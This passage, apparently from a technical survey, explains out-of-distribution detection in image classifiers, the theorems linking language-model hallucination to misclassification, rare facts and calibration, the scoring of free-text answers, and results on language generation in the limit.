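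Both tasks developed around fixed lists. Newer image-text models learn from captioned pictures and can compare an image with any phrase, so a list of training labels no longer determines what is unknown to them. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 such models on 30,752 images of 553 unusual concepts. It counted a concept as recognized if the match between image and phrase exceeded a threshold set separately for each model. Recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. These models can still face a forced choice, because they compare an image only with the phrases someone supplies. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, attributes the models' bias toward known classes to this limit.

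The classic result on confidence is older. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a common kind of neural network whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that such a network can become almost certain about inputs that look nothing like its training data. The proof has four steps:

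1. The network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every label's score is a linear function of the input.
2. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex, the input cannot leave one and later return to it, so it eventually stays in a single region.
3. In that region, the score for label k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The gap between the top score and every other score therefore keeps growing with α.
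4. As the gaps grow, softmax pushes the top label's probability toward 1.

If three labels have scores of 0.3α, 0.2α and 0.1α, the top label gets a probability of 37% when α is 1, 67% when α is 10 and 99.995% when α is 100.

The proof requires that no two labels have the same vₖ in a region, which is nearly always true. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, which is a more serious restriction because the brightness of a pixel has a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. A network trained on ten categories of small photographs, mostly animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs from those categories and still averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers.

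A classifier can have to choose a label from a fixed list without showing this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks whose scores depend on an input's distance from the training examples give nearly equal probabilities to all labels when that distance is large.

Remedies for ordinary networks work best on inputs that are very different from the training data. When Hein and colleagues trained their network to be unsure about images of random noise, its confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task, but its confidence on photographs of other everyday objects stayed at 76%. Another remedy is to add a label for "anything else". *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra label prevents a network from being nearly certain about inputs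 far from the training data. But many unfamiliar inputs are not far from that data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not for hamsters and mice.

Li and colleagues also tested 14 larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used several measures of confidence to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the networks also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

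### A photograph of an unknown animal

Biologists who monitor insects with cameras face this problem constantly, because most insect species have no scientific description. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, built a test from photographs of moths in three regions. They write that most classifiers rely on a "closed-world assumption", meaning that every category met in use also appeared in training. This differs from Reiter's rule about unproved facts. They trained classifiers on each region's known species and compared 38 methods of detecting species absent from training. The simplest method flags an image when its highest softmax probability is low.

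| Region | Known species | Accuracy on known species | AUROC for unseen local moths, simplest method | AUROC, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 2,497 | 89.7% | 0.867 | 0.874 |
| Western Europe | 2,603 | 88.4% | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Central America | 636 | 85.4% | 0.867 | 0.900 |

The simplest method did about as well as any other in the first two regions. In Central America, training with extra photographs of other moths helped. Moths from Australia were mostly easier to detect than unseen local ones, which tend to be closer relatives of the known species.

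In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from this resemblance. An unknown moth may closely resemble one known species, so a test of whether it differs from moths in general will miss it. Their system learns a separate boundary around each known species, using photographs of other moths as lookalikes. It reached an AUROC of 0.958 for unseen local moths in Central America. Most of the gain over the earlier results came from a newer underlying network, on which one of Chen and colleagues' methods reached 0.950.

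The most realistic test uses 197 photographs, taken on an island in Panama, of 133 species absent from the training data, 59 of them probably new to science. On it, Tan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.961, but also a false positive rate of 16% at the threshold for a 95% true positive rate. If unknown species count as the positives, as they do for Chen and colleagues, that threshold would catch about 187 of the 197 unknown moths. It would also flag about 2,900 of the benchmark's 18,163 test photographs of known species. Because unknown species are rare in this combined set, only about one alarm in 17 would be correct, and experts would have a lot of checking to do even with a good detector.

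### What the list prevents

If someone shows the Central American classifier one of the 59 new species and it doesn't flag the image, it can only answer with one of the 636 species on its fixed list, all of which exist. A language model has no such list, so it could write a convincing Latin name that no biologist has ever used, and add a wingspan and a discoverer.

But a label is also a claim that the moth in the photograph belongs to the named species. For a new species, any label the classifier returns is false. If the moth closely resembles the named species, the resemblance is some evidence for the label, so the mistake is more like MYCIN's wrong diagnosis than a fabrication.

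The pet's birthday is a clearer case because the photograph is of a familiar kind and the correct date is on the list of 365. Kalai and colleagues point out that an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs, but no algorithm can learn to read birthdays from pictures, because birthdays are essentially random. A well-calibrated classifier would give each date a probability of about 0.3% and return whichever came out slightly ahead, although nothing in the photograph or the training data would support it. Unless the guess is lucky, the answer is a fabrication, even though the system can only choose from 365 dates.

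A confidence threshold would stop nearly all of these birthday guesses, and Chow's reject rule and conformal methods develop that idea. A threshold is less reliable for the moth, because one known species may fit the photograph far better than the others. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any of the classes. Softmax probabilities measure only the first kind, so they can also be low for a familiar photograph that shows both a cat and a dog.

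A language model told to choose from a list can still give an answer that is not on it. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave all 1,000 ImageNet labels to four language models that accept images and told them to answer with one label. All four sometimes answered with something else, most often when no label on the list was correct.

| Model | Answers outside the list, all images | Answers outside the list, images with no correct label |
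|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 42.5% |

An answer outside the list violates the instruction but isn't necessarily false, though some researchers call such answers hallucinations. GPT-4o labelled one picture "seagull", which is not on the list, while the human annotators settled for "albatross", which is. A program can enforce the list by blocking every other output or replacing a stray answer with the nearest label. In this case, enforcing the list would replace an answer that may well be true with a false one.

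### Estimating an error rate

A classifier's closed output set makes its mistakes easy to count. Researchers take a random sample of inputs that it didn't train on, have people label them, and compare the labels. If it gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1000) ≈ 0.019

or about two percentage points either way. The margin depends on the size of the sample, not on how many photographs exist, and nobody needs to understand how the classifier works.

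The estimate assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the sample, which is the "closed world" of machine learning that Xu describes. In Chen and colleagues' test, the Central American classifier correctly labeled 85.4% of photographs of species on its list. If a fifth of the moths at a new site belonged to species not on the list and the system had to label every moth, its accuracy would fall to 0.8 × 85.4%, or about 68%, even if it remained as accurate on the listed species.

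The human labels must also be right. When Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photographs, they found that 38% had more than one correct label and 4.3% had none. With the new labels, GPT-4o's measured accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the best specialized classifier's stayed at about 90%. Kisel and colleagues count every answer as correct when no label fits, which can account for up to 4.3 points of any such rise.

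### Why free text is harder to score

A grader can check a classifier's answer with a single comparison between its label and the correct one. To grade free text, the grader must decide whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that paraphrase makes this set too large to list. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "the French capital" may all answer the same question.

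Test designers often avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, which turn the language model into a kind of classifier. But recognizing a correct answer can be much easier than producing one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the questions. By detecting differences between the right and wrong options, it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, where random guessing would score 10%.

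A second language model can now grade short answers if it has a correct answer to compare them with. On mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with a reliable rule-based checker on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A small grading model with the reference answers scored 0.97, a much larger one without them scored 0.72, and multiple choice scored 0.26. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports similar success with short answers to questions about the news, where all three AI graders agreed on 94.7% of 850 answers.

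Long answers are also harder to score because each one contains many claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for biographies and scored them with a program that extracts claims and searches the web for evidence. The average biography contained about 28 claims, and the program found support for 12 of them. When it scored the same responses twice, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. Two people independently judged 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them.

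A complete biography also has no fixed number of facts, so a score that rewards completeness needs an arbitrary target. Ignoring completeness, however, favours very short answers. One model in the study had the highest share of supported claims on biographies because it usually wrote a single brief sentence.

Changing the source of evidence had a larger effect than any of the five training methods Amatya and colleagues compared. When they checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length. If the scoring program finds no evidence for a true claim, it gives the claim the same mark as a false one. In effect, it applies the closed-world assumption to its search results and makes the same kind of mistake as the airline's database did about Chicago. Where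 the two human judges agreed, the program was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

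## Why producing a true statement is harder than recognizing one

Marking a claim as true or false is a classification problem with two labels, even if the claim came from a program that could have written anything. Kalai and colleagues used this fact to connect the errors of language models with those of classifiers. They circulated their argument in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Pretraining produces a base model, and post-training, which covers everything that follows, turns the base model into a chatbot.

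### The "Is it valid?" problem

The argument starts from a finite set of plausible texts, split into valid texts (V) and errors (E). The training texts follow a distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The model's error rate is the total probability that its own distribution, p̂, gives to E.

In a test of recognition, half the items are texts drawn from p and half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The task is to label each item "valid" or "error". A base model can take this test without extra training because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of items labeled incorrectly.

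The argument also needs a measure of calibration. Let T be the set of texts above the threshold. The calibration gap δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to T and the probability that a training text belongs to T. If the model gives T 70% of its probability and only 60% of training texts belong to it, δ is 0.1. The main theorem is then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

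If errors greatly outnumber valid texts and the model is well calibrated, the last two terms are small, and the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate. The proof treats wrong labels above and below the threshold separately:

1. Above the threshold, the wrongly labelled items are errors. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because errors fill half the test and there are |E| of them. The model produces each one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
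2. Below the threshold, the wrongly labelled items are valid texts. Let B be the set of all texts below the threshold. Training texts fill half the test and contain no errors, so these wrong labels make up half of p(B).
3. The model's own probability for B is within δ of p(B). Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.
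4. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Imitating real text well can lead a language model to make things up. Some true statements, such as those giving the birthdays of private individuals, are individually rare but common as a group. A calibrated model has to give statements of this kind about as much probability as they have in real text. If it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, most of that probability goes to false ones.

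The factor of two partly reflects the design of the test. A person who knows nothing can label half the items correctly by flipping a coin, but will almost never guess a stranger's birthday correctly. If the model labels every item correctly, T equals V and the error rate is exactly δ. Spelling is close to this case. "Greatings" breaks a pattern that the training data repeats constantly, so a well-calibrated base model rarely writes it.

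### Two models that don't know a birthday

Suppose a model gives each of the 365 possible dates for Kalai's birthday the same probability, and leave abstention aside for the moment. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date gets the label "error". That is right for the wrong dates and wrong for the true one, which fills half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives

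2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364

or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%, so the bound is almost exact.

A model that always says "I don't know" avoids all errors by giving up calibration. Suppose that 80% of the training texts on this question give the date and 20% say "I don't know", which now counts as valid. The model gives the true date no probability, so the date gets the wrong label, and it makes up 40% of the test. "I don't know" is the only text above the threshold. The model gives it 100%, against 20% in the training texts, so δ is 0.8. The theorem then gives 0.8 − 2/364 − 0.8, which is slightly below zero, so it sets no minimum error rate for this model.

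However, giving up calibration doesn't by itself prevent errors. A model that always answers "1 January" is also badly calibrated, and it always gets Kalai's birthday wrong.

Base models are unlikely to behave in either of these ways, because pretraining rewards calibration. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts and penalizes a model for giving low probability to texts that occur. Suppose someone multiplies the probabilities of all the texts in T by a number s and then rescales everything to sum to one. At s = 1, the loss changes with s at the rate

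p̂(T) − p(T)

and the size of this rate is δ. In the example with 70% and 60%, the rate is 0.1, so making s slightly smaller would reduce the loss. If a model is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment, training should continue to reduce δ until it is close to zero.

This argument does not depend on the model writing one word at a time. People sometimes blame fabrication on word-by-word generation, because a model that has begun "Adam Kalai was born on" without knowing the date has no good way to finish. Kalai and Vempala had already pointed out that any distribution over whole documents can also be written as a distribution over next words, and that the two training objectives are identical. They acknowledge that the limited computation at each step may cause additional errors.

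### What the number of possible outputs contributes

Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, in which each question has exactly one correct answer and abstention isn't allowed. It needs no assumption about calibration:

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × m

Here C is the number of options, and m is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve on the validity test at any threshold.

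The proof uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, so an answer with a probability of 0.3 gets the label "valid" 30% of the time. The chance that the correct answer gets the label "invalid" therefore equals the model's error rate. Correct answers make up half the test, so these mistakes add half the error rate to the average misclassification rate. Wrong answers labeled "valid" add at most 1/(C − 1) of that amount. The average is therefore at most the error rate times C/(2(C − 1)). Since m can't be higher than the average, rearranging gives the theorem.

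If nothing is known about a fact, labelling its possible answers is no better than flipping a coin, so m is 1/2. The minimum error is then simply the error rate of blind guessing:

| Options | 2(1 − 1/C) | Minimum error when m = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 365 | 1.995 | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.999998 | 99.9999% |

The middle column never reaches 2, so going from two options to any larger number can at most double the minimum error if m stays the same. But m can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and if it is 0, the minimum error is 0 however many options there are. A short list makes a lucky guess more likely but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The classifier that labels pets with birthdays lacks that knowledge just as a language model that guesses dates does, although the classifier can give only 365 answers and the language model can write anything.

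A high m can also come from a poor model. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues ask such a model to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model uses only the words "out of", so it treats both prompts the same way and m is 1/2. It must be wrong at least half the time, even though the rule is simple and the training data contains many examples.

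### Facts that appear only once

One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so if a birthday is missing from the training data, the rest of the data doesn't help a model find it. To estimate how much a model will be missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a biologist photographs 100 moths, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in only one photograph. The Good-Turing method estimates a 20% chance that the next moth will belong to a species not yet photographed. Species seen exactly once were nearly missed, so their number indicates how many others were missed.

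Kalai and Vempala first applied this method to language models in 2024. They called facts that appear once in the training data "monofacts" and showed that a calibrated model should fabricate at about the rate at which they occur. If half of all posts about who ate what for lunch appear only once, about half of the lunch posts that the model generates should be false. Their version had no questions for the model to answer and no option to abstain. The later version includes both and counts "singletons", which are questions that the training data answers exactly once. It holds with a probability of at least 99%:

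error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Suppose that s is 20%, the questions are about birthdays, there are 100 million training examples and δ is zero. The minimum error rate is then

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be about 0.9 and the theorem would rule nothing out.

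The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that a model's output can't depend on answers absent from its training data. The proof can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. Whatever labels the model's probabilities imply for the possible answers, the misclassification rate on these questions then averages one half. The main theorem doubles this rate, so nearly all the probability that belongs to unseen answers turns into errors.

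Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that comes close to this minimum. It memorizes every answer it has seen. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training texts do and otherwise picks an answer at random. This learner is perfectly calibrated, and in the birthday example its error rate is at most about 20.1%. Adding "I don't know" to the training data is not enough to prevent its errors. If 30% of the texts about birthdays decline to give a date, the learner declines 30% of the time on birthdays it hasn't seen and guesses the other 70%. It copies the writers' rate of abstention, which has no connection with what is missing from the training set.

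Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in a data set that covers much of the web. People who build training sets work hard to remove duplicates, and in many kinds of data the share of items that appear once stays about the same as the collection grows. They mention public meeting notes as a source of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere.

### An experiment with film records and biographies

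Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models whose training data they controlled. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study, which *PNAS* published in February 2026.

For their first experiment, Miao and Kearns took film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained a simple model, which predicts each entry from the one before it, on 10,000 records and had it generate 10,000 more. Such a model can combine parts of true records into a false one, for example by naming Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*. By changing how often records repeated in the training data, they varied the share that appeared only once from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

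A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. The lower figure is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration rose along with the share of single records. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models and data sets, so they treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect. For a fixed sample size, a sample with more single records also has more distinct records, which give the model more material to splice. The experiment shows that fabrication increases with rare facts, but part of the increase may come from the weakness of such a simple model. Models that took more of the preceding entries into account memorized better and hallucinated less.

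The second experiment used two small neural language models, T5 and GPT-2, in two sizes each. Miao and Kearns trained them further on invented biographies that gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again made fewer false statements when that share was lower.

They then deliberately miscalibrated the models. In one run with the smaller T5, 27.65% of the biographies appeared only once. For the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, as the theorem would allow. The model's accuracy at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same, but would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training. The result was weaker for GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots.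 Repeating examples at the end of training increased its hallucinations, while repeating them at the start reduced them by 8–10%.

Repetition concentrates probability on a few well-learned facts, so the model is less likely to produce anything doubtful. Miao and Kearns warn that the model may also bring up the repeated facts too often. They compare this to a version of the chatbot Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened one of its internal features. The model therefore avoids some errors by stating a narrower range of facts.

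### Why models invent references

Language models' best-known fabrications are citations of works that don't exist, and rarity doesn't explain them. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so an article's title usually appears on web pages and CVs, in indexes and in the reference lists of other articles. Apart from very recent publications, few titles should be singletons, so the singleton theorem gives a minimum error rate close to zero for titles.

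Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to encode everything else it has learned. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* likewise proposes that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data. An invented title would then be the same kind of error as the trigram model's "his mind". This explanation is plausible, but none of the theorems establishes it.

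A database's advantage in producing titles may be that it stores them exactly. It either has a row with the title or returns nothing. A neural network has no separate row for each title, so if it has learned one imperfectly, it can still produce words typical of titles in that field, and nothing in the output shows where recall stops and invention starts. Kalai and Vempala conclude that it makes sense for a model to consult a database of facts while it writes, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data.

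A better method fixes some errors of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. But reasoning can't supply a birthday the model hasn't learned.

### How well the assumptions hold

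The theorems assume training data without errors, but real data contains many. Kalai and colleagues expect these errors to increase the model's error rate, though their proof doesn't cover this case. Their expectation is reasonable, since a model that imitates its data will repeat some of the mistakes in it.

For simplicity, the analysis also assumes that the set of plausible texts is finite. The validity test requires picking an error at random, with every error equally likely. This is impossible if there are infinitely many errors, so an infinite set needs different mathematics.

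The term |V|/|E| causes more practical difficulty. When the theorem covers many questions at once, this term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of errors for any question. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so including even one makes the term at least 1 and the bound uninformative. The bound is also uninformative for a request such as "write me a greeting", where most plausible replies are valid. It is most useful for one kind of question at a time, and only if wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones.

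Long answers fit the framework less well than short ones because it counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is entirely false. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it would be natural to measure degrees of hallucination instead. They also leave out cases where the text alone doesn't settle whether an answer is right, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model discusses cellphones.

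### Calibration before and after post-training

The most important assumption is calibration, and the evidence for it comes mainly from base models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compared the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers during post-training, and much less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that this is calibration over the letters A to D, while their theorem concerns calibration over whole pieces of information.

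In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each open-ended question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should answer about 70% of such questions correctly. This measure differs from δ, but it applies to meanings rather than single tokens. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters.

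Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and they were usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral 7B. The base version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for training with losses like cross-entropy. Base models also lost calibration when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, but they became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, even when it made up a modest share of the 50 answers.

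*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat training also makes models more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user.

The theorem therefore sets no useful minimum error rate for many finished chatbots. Whether they make fewer errors depends on how post-training changes them. Kalai and Vempala describe post-training as reducing hallucinations but worsening calibration, while *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers worsens calibration and increases hallucinations. Both can happen, as the birthday example shows. A model that always says "I don't know" and one that always says "1 January" are both badly calibrated, but only the second makes errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute confident errors after post-training to tests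 that give no credit for abstaining and so reward guessing.

### A program that never fabricates

Several writers have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is inevitable only for base models, and describe a program that never hallucinates. The program has a database that holds the answers to certain questions, for example which chemical symbol stands for gold, and a calculator that works out properly written sums, such as 3 + 8. It responds to everything else with "I don't know".

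This program is a very poor model of ordinary writing, which seldom consists of "I don't know", so its δ is very large. Its coverage is also low. But the calculator can work out sums that nobody has stored, so the program's outputs are not a fixed list. It avoids fabrication because every answer comes from a record or a rule, as a database answer does.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model that writes more freely could avoid errors by giving up calibration, and found that it mostly could not. They use Kalai and Vempala's original framework and define "innovation" as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, each unseen statement has at most a 1-in-1,000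 chance of being true, so on average at least 99.9% of the unseen statements the model produces will be false. This holds however well the model is calibrated, and whether it spreads its guesses widely or always makes the same one. Within this framework, a model can be sure of avoiding hallucination only if it never produces an unseen statement.

As Das and Srivastava explain, the framework defines truth narrowly. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it. A model trained on samples from Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This resembles the closed-world assumption, with a source of text in place of the database.

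Das and Srivastava also ran experiments with simple word-prediction models. When they repeated Miao and Kearns's set-up, the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were identical. They then trained models on 2,350 short customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely followed the share that were new. This is weak evidence about fabrication because the judges assessed whether a text made sense as a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it is still unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

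Their assumption about unseen statements fails wherever a rule is available. The calculator produces a new statement with almost every sum and makes no mistakes, because the rules of addition determine the true answer. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback could have a similar effect. If someone can check a model's statements and adjust the model accordingly, it may keep producing new statements with fewer errors.

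## What can be guaranteed when the set of possible outputs is infinite

The error bounds for pretraining assume a finite set of plausible texts. Other researchers allow infinitely many and ask whether a learner that sees only true statements can ever stop making false ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) formulates this question as a game. The game involves no probabilities or calibration, and it places no restrictions on how the learner computes.

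### A game with one forbidden number

The game starts with a list of candidate languages. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target and shows the learner strings only from that language, one at a time and in any order, eventually showing every one. After each example, the learner names a string it has not been shown and gets no feedback. The learner "generates in the limit" if, from some step onward, every string it names belongs to the target.

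Charikar and Pabbaraju's *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) gives a small example. The strings are the positive integers, and the target is either all of them or all but one. Each number stands for a statement, and the excluded number, if there is one, stands for a plausible falsehood.

Suppose the learner has seen 1 to 6, 8 and 9. The number 7 may be forbidden, or the adversary may be saving it for later. The same is true of 10, 11 and every other number not yet shown, so the learner can never be certain that a new number is true. It can still win easily by always naming the number just above the largest one it has seen. Once the examples pass the forbidden number, every answer will be right. The learner therefore makes only a finite number of errors, but it never finds out when they have stopped.

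The learner's guarantee covers only the sequence of answers as a whole. It has no support for any single answer, whereas a sound database has a proof for each one.

### Why generation is always possible

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm generates in the limit for every countable collection of candidates, meaning one whose members can be written as a list, even an endless one. Such collections include all the languages that grammars or computer programs define, because every grammar and program is a finite text, and finite texts can be listed.

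The result was surprising because of earlier work on identification, a harder version of the game in which the learner must name the target. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identification is impossible even for simple collections such as the regular languages, which machines with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is possible exactly when every candidate has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. "All numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers leaves some number out, and the candidate that lacks only that number contains that entire finite set.

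An obvious method of generating is to use the first candidate on the list that fits the examples. If the list begins with "all numbers", this fails, because that candidate fits whatever the adversary shows. The learner would keep it forever and might go on naming the forbidden number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a more cautious rule:

1. At step t, take the first t candidates and drop any that lack one of the examples.
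2. Call a remaining candidate "critical" if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it.
3. Name the first unseen string in the last critical candidate.

Suppose the list is "all numbers", "all but 1", "all but 2" and so on, the forbidden number is 7, and the adversary shows the remaining numbers in order.

| Step | Shown so far | Last critical candidate | Learner names | Correct? |
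|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1–5 | all numbers | 6 | yes |
| 6 | 1–6 | all numbers | 7 | no |
| 7 | 1–6, 8 | all numbers | 7 | no |
| 8 | 1–6, 8, 9 | all but 7 | 10 | yes |
| 9 | 1–6, 8–10 | all but 7 | 11 | yes |

"All but 7" is eighth on the list, so the algorithm first considers it at step 8. From then on it never names 7.

The proof for the general case relies on the target having some position on the list. Any earlier candidate that lacks one of the target's strings drops out when the adversary shows that string. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the target, so the target becomes critical and stays critical. Every critical candidate further down the list is a subset of the target, so the last one can supply only true strings.

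### What the algorithm gives up

A cautious algorithm also avoids some true outputs. If the target were "all numbers" and the adversary held 7 back, the algorithm would still avoid 7, although 7 would be true. In this example it avoids only one number at a time, but with other collections it leaves out far more true outputs.

In another example, the candidates are "all numbers" and, for each limit j, "the powers of two, plus every number up to j". After seeing 1 to 5, 8 and 16, the algorithm chooses the candidate with limit 5 and outputs 32. If the target is "all numbers", that candidate contains only 22 of the first million. The limit rises as more examples arrive, but the chosen candidate is always missing almost all numbers.

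Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, give an extreme case in English. A program that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on wins the game because each sentence is new and valid, even though the program has learned little English beyond counting.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether any algorithm that stops making errors must lose breadth in this way. To study this, later researchers let the learner propose a set of strings after each example, much as a trained model can produce many texts. The learner has exact breadth if this set eventually contains every true string not yet shown and nothing else.

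In the original example with one forbidden number, no learner can achieve this:

1. The adversary holds back 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. As far as the learner can tell, 1 is forbidden, so at some point it must leave 1 out of its set.
2. When it does, the adversary shows 1. The learner had left out a true number.
3. The adversary now holds back the smallest number it has not shown and shows larger ones until the learner leaves that number out too. Then it shows that number and moves on to the next.
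4. If this goes on forever, every number appears, so the target is "all numbers". But the learner has wrongly left out a true number infinitely many times.

If the learner at some stage refuses to leave the missing number out, the adversary never shows it. That number is then forbidden, and the learner's set contains a falsehood forever. (The adversary must choose its target at the start, but it can work out in advance how a given learner will respond.)

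Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that the conflict is general. If a collection does not allow identification, no model in a large class can both avoid errors and have exact breadth. The class includes every model that writes one token at a time, however it chooses each token. The result holds even without a hostile adversary, when the examples are random draws from a fixed distribution, because an unseen number may be valid but rare.

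The proof shows how a generator with breadth could be used to identify the target. Suppose such a generator existed for the forbidden-number game. We could check whether it can produce 7. If it could not, and nobody had shown 7, then we would know that 7 is forbidden, which true examples alone do not tell us.

A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), removed the restriction on the type of generator and showed that, for any countable collection, exact breadth is possible if and only if identification is. The same method rules out some weaker goals when identification is impossible. For instance, no generator can then guarantee a strictly lower hallucination rate on the true target than on every other candidate.

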